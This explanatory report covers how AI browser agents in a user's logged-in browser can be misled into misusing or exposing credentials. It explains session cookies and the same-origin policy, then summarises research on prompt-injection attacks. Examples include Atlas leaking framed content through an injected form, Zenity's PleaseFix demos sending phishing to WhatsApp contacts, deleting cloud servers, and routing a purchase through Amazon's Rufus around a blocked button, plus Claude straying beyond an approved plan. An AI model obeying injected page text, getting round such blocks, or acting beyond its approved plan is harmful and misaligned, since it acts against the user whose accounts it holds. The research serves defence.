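# Credential and session-token exposure when AI agents act inside a user's logged-in browser

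## What is a login session, and what is a browser agent?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a user's task. A user might ask one to compare flights, file an invoice or answer a message. Many browser agents run inside the user's everyday browser, which is signed in to their email, bank and workplace accounts, so the agent is signed in too. Anyone who misleads the agent can then act on those accounts, and can sometimes obtain the passwords and keys for them.

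The harm depends on what happens to the login. A misled agent may only use it, for instance to send an email from the open account, without learning the password. It may read a secret, such as a password or one-time code, into the text that the AI model processes. Or it may send the secret to someone else. Security people call harmful use of a login from inside the user's own browser in-session misuse. They call it credential theft when someone copies a password, key or token to use it elsewhere. A defence against theft may do nothing to stop misuse, because of how websites remember who has logged in.

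### From password to session cookie

Suppose a woman signs in to her webmail with her password and a six-digit code from her phone. The mail server checks both, and she then opens dozens of messages without having to enter either again. MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, explains that HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next. The site therefore needs another way to link her later requests to her sign-in.

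After a user logs in, the server generates a random number called a session ID, records that it belongs to her account, and sends a copy to her browser. The browser stores the copy as a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back with each later request to the site. The server looks up the ID to link each request to her account. NIST's *Session Management*, a guideline from the US standards agency, requires session IDs to have at least 64 bits from an approved random generator. If a site follows it, there are at least 18 billion billion possible values, which makes guessing an ID impractical.

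The server checked the password and the phone code once, before it issued the cookie, and from then on it checks only the cookie. Such a cookie is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of identity. A thief who copies it to another computer needs neither the password nor the phone code. The *Session Management Cheat Sheet* from the security organisation OWASP describes the session ID as temporarily equivalent to the strongest login method the site uses, including fingerprints and smartcards. NIST says that cookies "are not authenticators" but can serve as short-term secrets. These descriptions are compatible because the server accepts the cookie even though it doesn't prove who is at the keyboard.

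Sites can limit how long a stolen cookie works and what it can be used for. A site can end a session after a period of inactivity, after a fixed time, or when a request arrives from an unfamiliar device. It can also replace the session ID at intervals, or ask for the password again before a risky step such as changing the password. Each site decides which of these measures to use. MDN notes that OWASP recommends cookies that are deleted when the user closes the browser, but that many websites use persistent ones anyway. A reopened browser may therefore still hold last week's logins, and an agent working in it starts with all of them.

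A session token is any value in the browser that proves a login has already taken place. Cookies are the most common kind. Some sites have the browser hold a digitally signed token that contains the user's permissions. The server has no record it can delete to end the session, so developers usually make these access tokens short-lived and add a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new ones. NIST warns that access and refresh tokens can remain valid long after the session has ended and the user has left.

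### Where the browser keeps logins

Cookies sit in the browser's cookie store, in the user's profile on the device. Other tokens often sit in local storage, an area that each website gets for its own data. In a cross-site scripting attack, an attacker runs code inside a site's page. That code can read the site's local storage, so NIST advises against keeping session secrets there. If a site marks a cookie HttpOnly, the browser blocks all scripts from reading it.

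MDN notes that the attacker's code cannot read an HttpOnly cookie but can still send requests to the site from the user's browser, which attaches the cookie to each one. The code therefore has the user's privileges without reading the cookie, and the same applies to browser agents.

The browser's built-in password manager normally keeps saved passwords encrypted on the device and fills them into a login form when the page's address matches. Once filled in, a password is outside the encrypted store and in the DOM, the browser's internal structure of the page. The dots in the password field only hide it from someone looking at the screen. Exported passwords have even less protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a help page for users of a discontinued browser, tells them to delete their exported password file after importing it elsewhere, because anyone can read the passwords in it.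 It also tells them not to share cookie or session files, which work for whoever holds them.

A password manager extension, such as 1Password's, is an additional program inside the browser. It has its own encrypted store, the password vault, which the user unlocks with a master password or a fingerprint. The vault is available in each browser the user works in, and it often holds payment cards, private notes and the keys that generate one-time codes as well as website logins. Like the built-in manager, the extension offers a login only on the matching site, which protects people from lookalike pages. It also adds a second set of secrets and buttons to the browser where an agent may be working.

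### The bank tab and the hostile tab

People routinely keep a bank page open in one tab while they wander around the web in another. What makes this tolerable is the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a page of one origin from reading pages or stored data of another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write it as a triple:

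o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

When a script on page k requests data that belongs to page s, the browser allows the access only if the two pages' origin triples match exactly, so that o(k) = o(s). *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, gives the example of Wikipedia's address with and without the leading "www", which browsers treat as different origins. Two articles on the same host share an origin because the path after the host name does not count.

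So if the second tab holds a hostile page, its scripts cannot read the account balance in the first tab, press buttons there or look at the bank's cookies. Loading the bank inside a frame on the hostile page does not help the attacker, because the frame keeps the bank's origin. The aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering in their sessions with honest ones, according to *Same Origin Policy* from W3C, the web's main standards body.

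The same-origin policy restricts sending requests to other sites less than it restricts reading their responses. A hostile page can make the browser send a request to the bank, and the browser may attach the bank's cookie, so the request looks like the customer's own. This is called cross-site request forgery, and websites need their own defences against it. One is a cookie setting called SameSite, which restricts when the browser sends the cookie with requests that other sites start. Another is to include in forms a secret value that an outsider cannot supply.

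The policy restricts scripts but not the user, who can read a number in the bank tab and type it into the other one. Wang and colleagues count such copying as authorised, since the user knows about it and chose to do it. A browser agent is software, but it moves between pages the way a user does.

### How the agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop, which *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes as follows. The software around the model turns the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out in the browser. The loop then repeats with the resulting page. The user states the task once, at the beginning.

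If the woman with the webmail account asks an agent for the date of her dentist's appointment, the first round might give the model the text of her inbox. The model tells the browser to type "dentist" into the search box. The browser does so and requests the results from the mail server, attaching her session cookie as it does with every request. The server receives an ordinary search from a valid session. In the next round, the model gets the list of results and picks a message to open. It then finds the date in that message and finishes. The model does not need to see the cookie at any step.

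Browser agents differ in what the model receives from each page. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that read the DOM, agents that look at screenshots, and hybrids that do both. An agent that reads only the DOM can find every button and link precisely, but it misses text inside images. Screenshots are closer to what a person sees. Hybrids can handle more pages, but they also give an attacker more ways to feed them text.

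The agent also keeps a record of the user's instructions, its observations and its answers at each step, which Wang and colleagues call the interaction history. The agent needs this record to avoid forgetting its task halfway through, but the record also means that something it read in the webmail is still available when it reaches a form on a different site. Hossen concludes that the agent is itself a channel between origins that the browser otherwise keeps apart. Data can cross between sites through the agent even though the browser still enforces the same-origin policy against every script.

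### Prompt injection

The model receives the user's task and the page's content together as text, and nothing reliably marks which sentences are instructions. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or document that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction.

In a harmless case, a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe for lentil soup. A reader's comment on the page asks any AI reading it to end its summary with a short poem about penguins, and the agent gives the user the ingredients, the cooking time and a poem. This worked because the commenter could post on the page and the model could not distinguish a stranger's request from the user's. The commenter did not have to break into anything or run any code.

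The same mistake can do more harm in a signed-in browser, because the stranger's request may concern the user's mail instead of penguins. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents read comments, forum posts and advertisements along with everything else on a page. Hossen lists shared documents, support tickets and product reviews among the places where an outsider can write. After testing seven products in early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that when an agent has access to several origins at once, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This weakens the policy, because a browser checks for an exact match of scheme, host and port, while a model's resistance varies with the wording of the page.

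### Four arrangements

How much a misled agent can do depends first on whose browser it controls. Products on the market in December 2026 fall into four groups.

| Arrangement | Where the browser runs | Logins at the start | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built into the browser | User's device | Those of the user's browser | Perplexity Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, BrowserOS |
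| Agent as an extension | User's device | Those of the user's browser | Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT's Chrome extension |
| Separate browser on the device | User's device | None, unless the user imports them | Built-in browsers of the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps |
| Cloud browser | Provider's computer | None | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser |

A built-in agent usually appears as a panel beside the page, in a browser that the user also operates by hand. Products differ a good deal in what they let the agent do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Edge, Brave and Firefox had more limited agent features and better security properties than Comet or Chrome with Gemini.

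An extension adds the agent to a browser the user already has. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions the user grants at installation, including one to read the text of web pages and another to click, type and take screenshots. OpenAI's extension also works in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. In October, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the extension can now send messages, fill in forms and download files in open tabs in Work mode, ChatGPT's setting for longer tasks, but only reads them in Chat mode.

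Some agents work in a separate browser on the user's device instead of the user's everyday browser. The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own state, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing cookies and signed-in sessions. Claude's desktop app has a similar browser for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

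Such a browser starts out separate from the user's own, but it can take on the user's logins. When first opened, Claude's version offers to import cookies from the user's browser. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, the user can choose which sites to import, but every site is selected by default. Banking, email and sign-in providers are labeled and listed first. A user who accepts the defaults gives the agent much the same logins that the extension would have had. This authorized import also shows how a bearer credential works, since transferring the cookies to another browser transfers the logins without anyone typing a password. Anthropic strongly advises against using either Claude's built-in browser or its Chrome extension for sensitive matters such as financial accounts.

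A cloud browser runs on the provider's computer, with its own cookies and logins. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the one in ChatGPT Work does not use the open tabs, saved passwords, cookies or existing sign-ins of the user's personal browser. When a task needs an account, the user signs in through a special form, and the session persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. A cloud browser can therefore also accumulate logins over a few months of use. Shapira and colleagues noticed this persistence in 2025 in Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and called the type "semi-stateful".

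The other three arrangements all count as local execution, meaning the browser the agent controls runs on the user's own device. The term doesn't refer to the AI model, which commonly runs on a server.

Much of the published testing concerns ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's discontinued browser with a built-in agent. Atlas came out in October 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the closure on July 9, 2026 and set August 9 as the last day. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the company was moving the browser agent's abilities into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The Next Web interpreted the closure as OpenAI cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. Neither account gives security as the motive, although The Next Web mentions that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers,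 including Atlas, into leaking credentials. Former Atlas users who stay with OpenAI now choose between the extension, the desktop app's browser and the cloud browser, and that choice determines which logins the agent starts with.

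## Which credentials can an agent in the user's browser read or use?

An agent that starts with the user's logins can use almost all of them but can read only some of the secrets behind them. It has to read a secret before it can copy it elsewhere. What the agent can read or use depends on the kind of secret and on the agent's tools.

| Secret | Use the login | Read the secret | Carry it away |
|---|---|---|---|
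| Session cookie marked HttpOnly | Yes, by opening or clicking anything on the site | Not with a script in the page, but possibly with debugging tools or access to the disk | Only after reading it; the copy works until the session ends |
| Token in the page's local storage | Yes, because the site's own code sends it along | Yes, if the agent can run scripts in the page | After reading it; the copy works until the token expires |
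| Password typed into a form | Yes, by pressing the sign-in button | Yes, if the agent gets the field's contents from the DOM; a screenshot shows only dots | After reading it; the copy works until the user changes the password, unless the site asks for a second proof of identity |
| Password in an unlocked vault | Yes, if the password manager fills it in | Yes, once it is in the form, or if the agent can open the vault's own page | As for a typed password |

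Once an agent has read a secret, it can send it elsewhere without any special tool, by typing it into a comment box or opening a web address that contains it. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a January 2026 threat analysis by a security company's research team, notes that a browser can send requests to any domain on the web. The practical barriers are therefore what the agent can read, where the browser lets it write, and whether the model follows the attacker's instructions.

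### A cookie the agent never sees

The woman with the webmail account now asks her agent to confirm the dentist's appointment. Her session cookie is marked HttpOnly, so scripts in the page cannot read it. According to MDN's *Set-Cookie header*, browsers also prevent those scripts from reading the header that delivers the cookie.

When the agent types an email reply and clicks Send, the mail site's script puts the text into a request. The browser adds the session cookie and sends the request to the server. The email goes out, although neither the script nor the AI model ever had the cookie's value.

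The SameSite setting doesn't change this. Under its strictest value, Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that originate from the site that set it. The agent clicks Send on the mail site's own page, so the browser includes the cookie. For the same reason, Zenity Labs concludes that a website cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the logged-in user's.

HttpOnly still makes theft harder, because an attacker who cannot copy the cookie has to work through the agent in the user's browser while the session lasts. Closing the browser doesn't reliably end the session. According to MDN, many browsers can restore the previous tabs on reopening, which also restores cookies that were meant to be deleted when the browser closed.

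The HttpOnly attribute only stops scripts in web pages from reading a cookie. An agent that can access the computer's hard disk or use debugging tools, which operate outside the page, may therefore be able to read a cookie that the site's own scripts cannot.

### Screenshots, page text and masked fields

According to Zenity Labs, Claude in Chrome can read a page in three ways. It can take a screenshot, extract the plain text, or request an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the DOM in which every button and text box has an identifier.

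An agent can read secrets that a page displays in full just by opening the page. These include the one-time code in an email, the recovery codes a site displays after setup, and the API key (a password for software) on a developer's settings page. The agent can't read a password from a screenshot if the login form displays it as dots.

Text from the DOM can include content that isn't on the screen, such as the part of the page below the window's edge and elements that the site has hidden. To block forged requests, many sites put a secret value in their forms, usually in a hidden field. An agent that reads hidden fields can read that value.

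The DOM also holds the characters behind the dots in a password field. Whether the model receives them depends on the software that turns the DOM into text, which could leave out the contents of password fields. The exposure is usually brief, since the password is in the field only from when someone types it until the site accepts it and loads the next page. After that, the agent uses a session cookie again.

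### Scripts, network logs and the console

Several companies have given their agents tools similar to those built into browsers for web developers to inspect their sites. Zenity Labs extracted Claude in Chrome's tool list from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The list included tools to run JavaScript (the language of web page scripts) in the open page, list the page's network requests and read its console, where sites print messages for their developers.

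Running scripts gives an agent the most access of the three. A script the agent runs in the mail page has the same access as the mail site's own code, so it can read tokens in local storage and any cookie without the HttpOnly attribute. The same-origin policy does not stop it, because the script runs inside the mail site's origin. Zenity Labs compares this to cross-site scripting, in which an outsider has to find a flaw in the site to run a script there. Here the agent's developer supplies that ability, so an attacker only has to influence how the agent uses it.

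OpenAI's *In-app browser* describes a narrower version, in which the company's coding agent Codex could run "read-only page inspection JavaScript" in the browser inside its app. This limit protects the page from changes but does less to protect a stored token, since a thief only needs to read it. Whether the token is exposed would depend on which reads OpenAI permits.

Claude's network tool lists the requests from a tab, including their addresses but not their headers or contents. Cookies travel in the headers, so they don't appear in the list. However, some sites put secrets in the addresses. Zenity Labs mentions session identifiers and OAuth tokens, which let one app act on a user's account at another. The console can also contain secrets if a site's developers print them there while debugging and forget to remove the message.

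In June 2026 OpenAI added a developer mode to Codex. In this mode, the agent can use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind Chrome's developer tools, to inspect console output, network traffic and page state, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is making Codex more useful in Chrome and the cloud* (2026). Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, explains that the user must first enable full access to the protocol in the settings.

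In *I observed ChatGPT Web's DOM, communications, and API responses*, Nishimura (2026) tried the mode four days after its release. He had Codex open ChatGPT in his logged-in Chrome and post one short message while it recorded what the browser did. The message produced 163 network requests. Codex could retrieve the contents of the server's responses, and one contained a short-lived token that never appeared on the screen. Nishimura chose not to save its value. He also cropped his screenshots because the first one had captured personal details in the sidebar.

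The trial shows that an agent with these tools can read a secret the page never displays. The developer was examining his own account, with no attacker involved, and the trial did not include cookies. But Chrome's developer tools show HttpOnly cookies to the user, so an agent with the full protocol could probably read those as well.

### Autofill, vaults and files

An agent may be able to obtain a saved password without access to the browser's password store. If the agent opens the login page of a shop where the user has an account, Chrome may fill in the password, leaving it as exposed as a typed one. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex for Chrome* (2026) therefore counts automatically filled passwords among the things OpenAI's extension works with, along with cookies, OAuth tokens and session storage. Signing out of the shop before giving the agent a task may not help much if the browser offers to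 sign in again.

A password manager checks the page's address before filling in a password, which keeps the password off lookalike pages. However, it cannot prevent an agent from reading the password on the genuine page and typing it somewhere else.

A password manager extension also has its own pages, where the user can search the vault and reveal entries. Chrome prevents one extension from running scripts in another's pages, but an agent built into the browser may still be able to open the vault's page and view it as the user would. Researchers have demonstrated a way to reach passwords stored in 1Password. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* that the company is now trying to keep agents from seeing passwords at all.

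Extensions ask for permissions at installation, and these indicate what they could access. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* asks for access to the page debugger, data on all websites, bookmarks, downloads, and the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. By default, Codex also asks the user before it interacts with each new website. It asks before each use of the browsing history too, with no option to allow that permanently. The history is sensitive partly because it contains web addresses, including those of a company's internal systems.

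Chrome has a separate setting for an extension's access to local files, which the user must turn on before Codex can upload a document. Most documents contain no credentials, but the downloads folder may hold a forgotten password export.

### The University of Washington study

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington compared seven products on several of these channels. They tested the newest stable versions of Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. Atlas appears twice in the results because it had an ordinary chat mode and an agent mode that could act on pages.

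Roesner and Kohlbrenner built small web pages about a fictional Alice and her favourite animals. The main page might mention cats, while a frame inside it mentioned horses and a page in another tab mentioned koalas. When they asked an agent which animals Alice liked, the answer showed which of these the agent had read. To test whether agents could read passwords, they typed a word into a masked field and asked what it was. They recorded a "yes" if an agent succeeded once, and tried at least three times with a fresh chat before recording a "no".

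| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads a masked password | Runs its own scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
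| Atlas, chat mode | No | Through chat memory | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Every agent tested could read page content that depended on the user's cookies. A test page mentioned pigs if the browser held a certain cookie and cows if it did not, and all the agents reported pigs. They either read the page as the browser had already loaded it or loaded it again with the user's cookies. In Atlas's agent mode, this worked only after the user had chosen the "logged in" setting. Zenity Labs complains that Claude in Chrome has no such setting and is logged in wherever the user is.

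Access to frames matters because web pages often contain many of them, including advertisements from other companies. Four products read frames from other sites as readily as frames from the same site. The rest ignored both kinds, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. A product that restricts access to frames does not necessarily restrict access to tabs. Copilot responded as if the page had no frames, but it was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking permission.

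Roesner and Kohlbrenner typed a word into a password field, which displayed it as dots, and both Claude in Chrome and Atlas's agent mode returned the word. When asked how, Claude said it had used a tool that reads the DOM. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that models' accounts of their own workings are not always reliable, but a screenshot could not have contained the word. Because the word was typed by hand, the test does not directly cover passwords that a browser fills in, although those end up in the same kind of field.

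Claude was also the only agent that ran its own scripts. When the researchers asked, it changed the background colour of a page and of an embedded frame from another site. A script that can do this can also change what a button does or read the frame's stored data.

An agent's memory could also carry information between sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had collected from earlier pages and conversations. Atlas in chat mode suggested visiting two tabs in turn and then asking about both, but it sometimes mixed up which page contained what.

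### The theft on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner combined two of these abilities into an attack on Atlas in agent mode. Their page contained an injected instruction, a form, and a frame from a different domain. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas summarised the page together with the frame and typed the result into the form, which submitted itself to the researchers' server. Atlas thereby disclosed content from the frame that the same-origin policy would have prevented any script on the outer page from reading.

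The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a hostile frame obtaining the contents of the page around it. This version is more worrying for ordinary users because an advertisement inside a signed-in webmail page could obtain the mail displayed there. A bank page in a frame, by contrast, may contain nothing private, since many sensitive sites block other sites from framing them and browsers often withhold cookies from framed pages. The University of Washington uses the webmail example in its account of the research.

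In these tests, text about Alice left the browser, but no password did. The researchers warn that passwords might leave the same way, since the same agent could read masked fields, but they did not demonstrate this. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet, they found the access such an attack needs but no injection that worked.

The researchers informed all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The paper says Perplexity did not reply either, but the University of Washington's account says it declined. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research.

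The injection was simplified, as OpenAI objected, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner wanted to learn what the browser would still prevent once an injection had succeeded. That is a reasonable thing to test, since OpenAI itself has acknowledged that models will remain vulnerable to some injections. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their April 2026 FAQ instead advises caution, especially with Claude in Chrome because it can run scripts.

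### "Cannot" and "will not"

A "no" in the results can mean that the agent had no access, or that it had access and the model declined to use it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner often could not tell which. The difference matters because rewording a request may get a model to use access it already has, but cannot give an agent a tool it lacks.

Firefox AI Mode cannot reveal the contents of frames because the agent never receives them. When the user clicks a button, Firefox puts the page's text, which excludes the frames, into a prompt that the user can see, and the agent receives only that prompt. It is less clear whether Atlas's chat mode can read frames. It sometimes included a frame's contents in a summary during early trials, but never did so in the official tests. The researchers suspect that the model had access to the frames throughout and had become less likely to describe them.

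Researchers also told each agent to follow the instructions on a page, which were to type words into a text field and a password field. Atlas in agent mode complied. Claude in Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused, citing reasons such as a rule against following instructions in web content. All three could type into pages when the user asked, so these refusals came from the model. Comet would not type into password fields even when the user asked, and the reason is hard to determine from the outside.

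Anthropic's permissions guide for its browser extension describes blocklists that keep Claude off certain sites, whatever the user has permitted. The guide also prohibits Claude from making purchases or handling sensitive credit card data. A rule like the one on card data governs how the model behaves on a page it can already read, so its reliability depends on the model following it.

In the cautious mode of Claude's browser extension, Claude presents a plan listing the steps it intends to take and the domains it expects to visit, and the user approves it. Zenity Labs found that an approved plan did not confine Claude to the listed domains. After a tester approved a plan to summarise a page, Claude also visited Wikipedia, which the plan had not mentioned. No attacker was involved, and the visit caused no harm. Google's planned limit for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, is meant to restrict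 which sites an agent can reach during a task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome would decide which sites are relevant.

### Changes since the tests

The study's results describe software from early 2026, before Atlas was retired, but the access that made the theft possible still exists. Cookies and sessions from Atlas did not carry over to users' new browsers, and OpenAI told users to sign in again.

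Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found no working injection for Comet, but in June Wang and colleagues got both Comet and Atlas to copy private data from one imitation website into another. Their test used the agent's memory instead of a frame. The agent first handled the user's data on one site, such as an airline's, and then encountered an injected instruction on the next.

They also showed that frames can leak data without an attacker. In tests of BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, they put a page with private information in a frame on another site's page. The user asked the agent to summarize the whole page and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The private information ended up in the box every time, with all the models they tried. They saw no such leak when the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no frame and no injection.

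Claude in Chrome still has its developer tools. As of September, Anthropic's help page described using them to debug websites by reading console errors, network requests and the state of the DOM. The page also called the extension "still risky" despite its added safety classifiers.

In May, the browser in OpenAI's Codex app could not open signed-in pages, so a tool that inspected pages there had few credentials to find. OpenAI says the built-in browser in its ChatGPT desktop app now supports signing in, autofill, password management and extensions. A user who signs in to many sites there will have a second browser full of logins that the agent can reach. OpenAI tells users to enter credentials only in the browser and never in the chat. This keeps a password out of the conversation when the user types it, but the password could still end up there if the agent can read it from the page.

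## How can a manipulated agent misuse a login without learning the password?

An attacker who can influence an agent in someone's logged-in browser can have it send email from that person's account without knowing the password. Computer scientists described this kind of failure long before browser agents existed. They call a program a confused deputy when someone without its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf.

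### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and choose a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the compiler's folder so it could store usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records.

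One customer told the compiler to save its debugging notes in the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that folder and let it overwrite the billing records. The customer had not broken into anything or learned anyone's password.

Hardy could not blame any one line of the compiler's code. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

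A browser agent is in much the same position. It has the user's authority on every site where the user is signed in, and it takes requests from the user and, if a prompt injection succeeds, from whoever wrote the page. When it clicks a button, the website normally checks only the login. Tymshare's customers could only choose where a file went, but an attacker can ask the agent to do anything the user could do. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* quotes Stav Cohen of the security company Zenity, who compares the agent to an employee already logged in to the user's email, files, calendar and work apps. The equivalent of Hardy's remedy would be to give the agent only the login that the task requires.

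### Forgery from the real page

The browser itself can also be a confused deputy. In cross-site request forgery, for example, a hostile page gets the browser to use the user's cookie on another site. *Grand Theft Atlas*, Zenity Labs' account of attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, argues that agents have revived this attack after websites spent two decades eliminating it. That overstates the success of the older defences. According to the technical article *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, the attempt to make browsers apply a SameSite restriction by default mostly failed because it broke too many sites. But an agent's request also gets past the defences that do work.

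Suppose the woman with the webmail account has her agent read a hostile page, which tricks it into sending an email in her name. The agent opens her mail site, starts a new message, types the text and clicks Send. Because the agent is using the real form, the browser also submits the secret value the site uses to detect forged requests.

Browsers also send servers a Sec-Fetch-Site header. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* explains that it indicates whether a request came from the same origin, a related site, an unrelated site or directly from the user. In this case the browser correctly reports the same origin. A site can also set a content security policy to restrict which scripts run in its pages. Shapira and colleagues point out that an attack through an agent gets around this policy because it doesn't need to inject a script.

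All these defences work as designed. The request comes from the mail site's own page in her browser, and the server has no information about why the agent clicked.

An agent can also read the site's response, which an attacker normally can't do through cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests of several products, which it does not name because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. In one test, an outside document led the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find the user's name there and send it out in a web address. Trail of Bits calls this "functionally identical to a CSRF attack". The comparison fits the way the browser reused the cookies but understates the result, because the agent also disclosed data from the account.

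In another test, the researchers sent a direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them to the researchers. An agent with a tool for using the page could send them through Instagram's own chat. No data would then have to pass from one website to another, so even a same-origin policy that applied to agents would not stop it. Any site that displays other people's writing beside the user's private data has this problem.

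Trail of Bits also carried out the reverse attack, which did not need any of the user's logins. A hostile page led the agent to open an emailed sign-in link, which logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. A user who didn't notice could then type private information into the attacker's account.

### The PleaseFix demonstrations

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents had the access needed to forge actions on other sites, but did not demonstrate a complete attack. Zenity demonstrated one at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, where it presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Chrome with Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Edge with Copilot under the name PleaseFix.

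Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* explains the name as a play on ClickFix, a fraud in which a fake error message persuades people to paste a harmful command into their computers. In PleaseFix, the attacker deceives the agent instead of the person. Zenity calls most of these attacks "zero-click" because the user never clicks on anything harmful, though the user does have to give the agent a task that exposes it to the attacker's text, such as summarising the inbox.

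The demonstrations included several kinds of in-session misuse, and these differ in how much the user can undo afterwards.

| Kind of misuse | What the agent did | Product | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private data | Sent the contents of a Gmail inbox to the researchers | Claude in Chrome | No |
| Sending messages | Sent a phishing message to every WhatsApp contact | Atlas | Not reliably, though the user can warn the contacts |
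| Buying | Had a tablet ordered to someone else's address | Atlas | By cancelling the order in time |
| Changing an account | Deleted running servers in an Amazon cloud account | Chrome with Gemini | Only with a backup |
| Granting access | Shared every file in a Google Drive | Claude in Chrome | By removing the outsider, but not from copies already made |
| Granting access | Added an outsider to a private code repository on GitHub | Atlas | As for Google Drive |

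The cases involving GitHub and the deleted servers began with false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later read and treated as facts about the user. A single click by the user or the agent was enough to plant them. The entries remain until the user clears the history, so the misuse can happen long after the visit that planted them.

An agent can also grant access by approving another app's request on a consent screen, which Hossen has studied. PleaseFix went beyond open logins in some cases, including one where the researchers took over a 1Password vault.

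### Messages and a purchase on Atlas

Zenity Labs chose Atlas as the most difficult target. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said Atlas had more safeguards than any other AI browser the company tested, according to the Russian news report *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026).

The first attack began with a comment under a popular post on X. A user reading the thread asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter it mentioned. The comment directed Atlas to a website the researchers had built, where the text made a task on WhatsApp look like part of signing up. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

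The attack used the login inside the browser. Zenity Labs does not describe any copying of a password, a session token or even the contact list from the browser. The attacker benefits from the sender's name, because people are more likely to trust a link from a friend.

Atlas had four safeguards against this. Three were classifiers (models that sort content into categories), which checked for malicious pages, for prompt injections, and for whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site. The model's standing instructions also required it to ask the user before sending a message. All four safeguards depended on a model's judgement, and the researchers got past all of them. Atlas turned an on-screen ribbon red to mark WhatsApp as sensitive and kept it red while sending the messages.

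The second attack also began with a comment on X. Atlas went to Amazon, put a tablet in the cart and replaced the delivery address with the researchers' own. It stopped at the final purchase button because OpenAI had blocked that click in the browser's code. The researchers tried for a couple of days to get past the block but could not.

Atlas could still type in Amazon's chat window, so the researchers had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and completed the purchase with the card already on file, so the researchers did not need the card number. Rufus then described the order as an Xbox that would arrive on Monday.

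Atlas and Rufus were both confused deputies in this purchase. Atlas used the user's login to act for the researchers, and Rufus was authorized to place orders for whoever was typing in the customer's session. OpenAI's block worked as intended, but it covered only one button, and the shop also accepted orders through Rufus.

### One mailbox, several accounts

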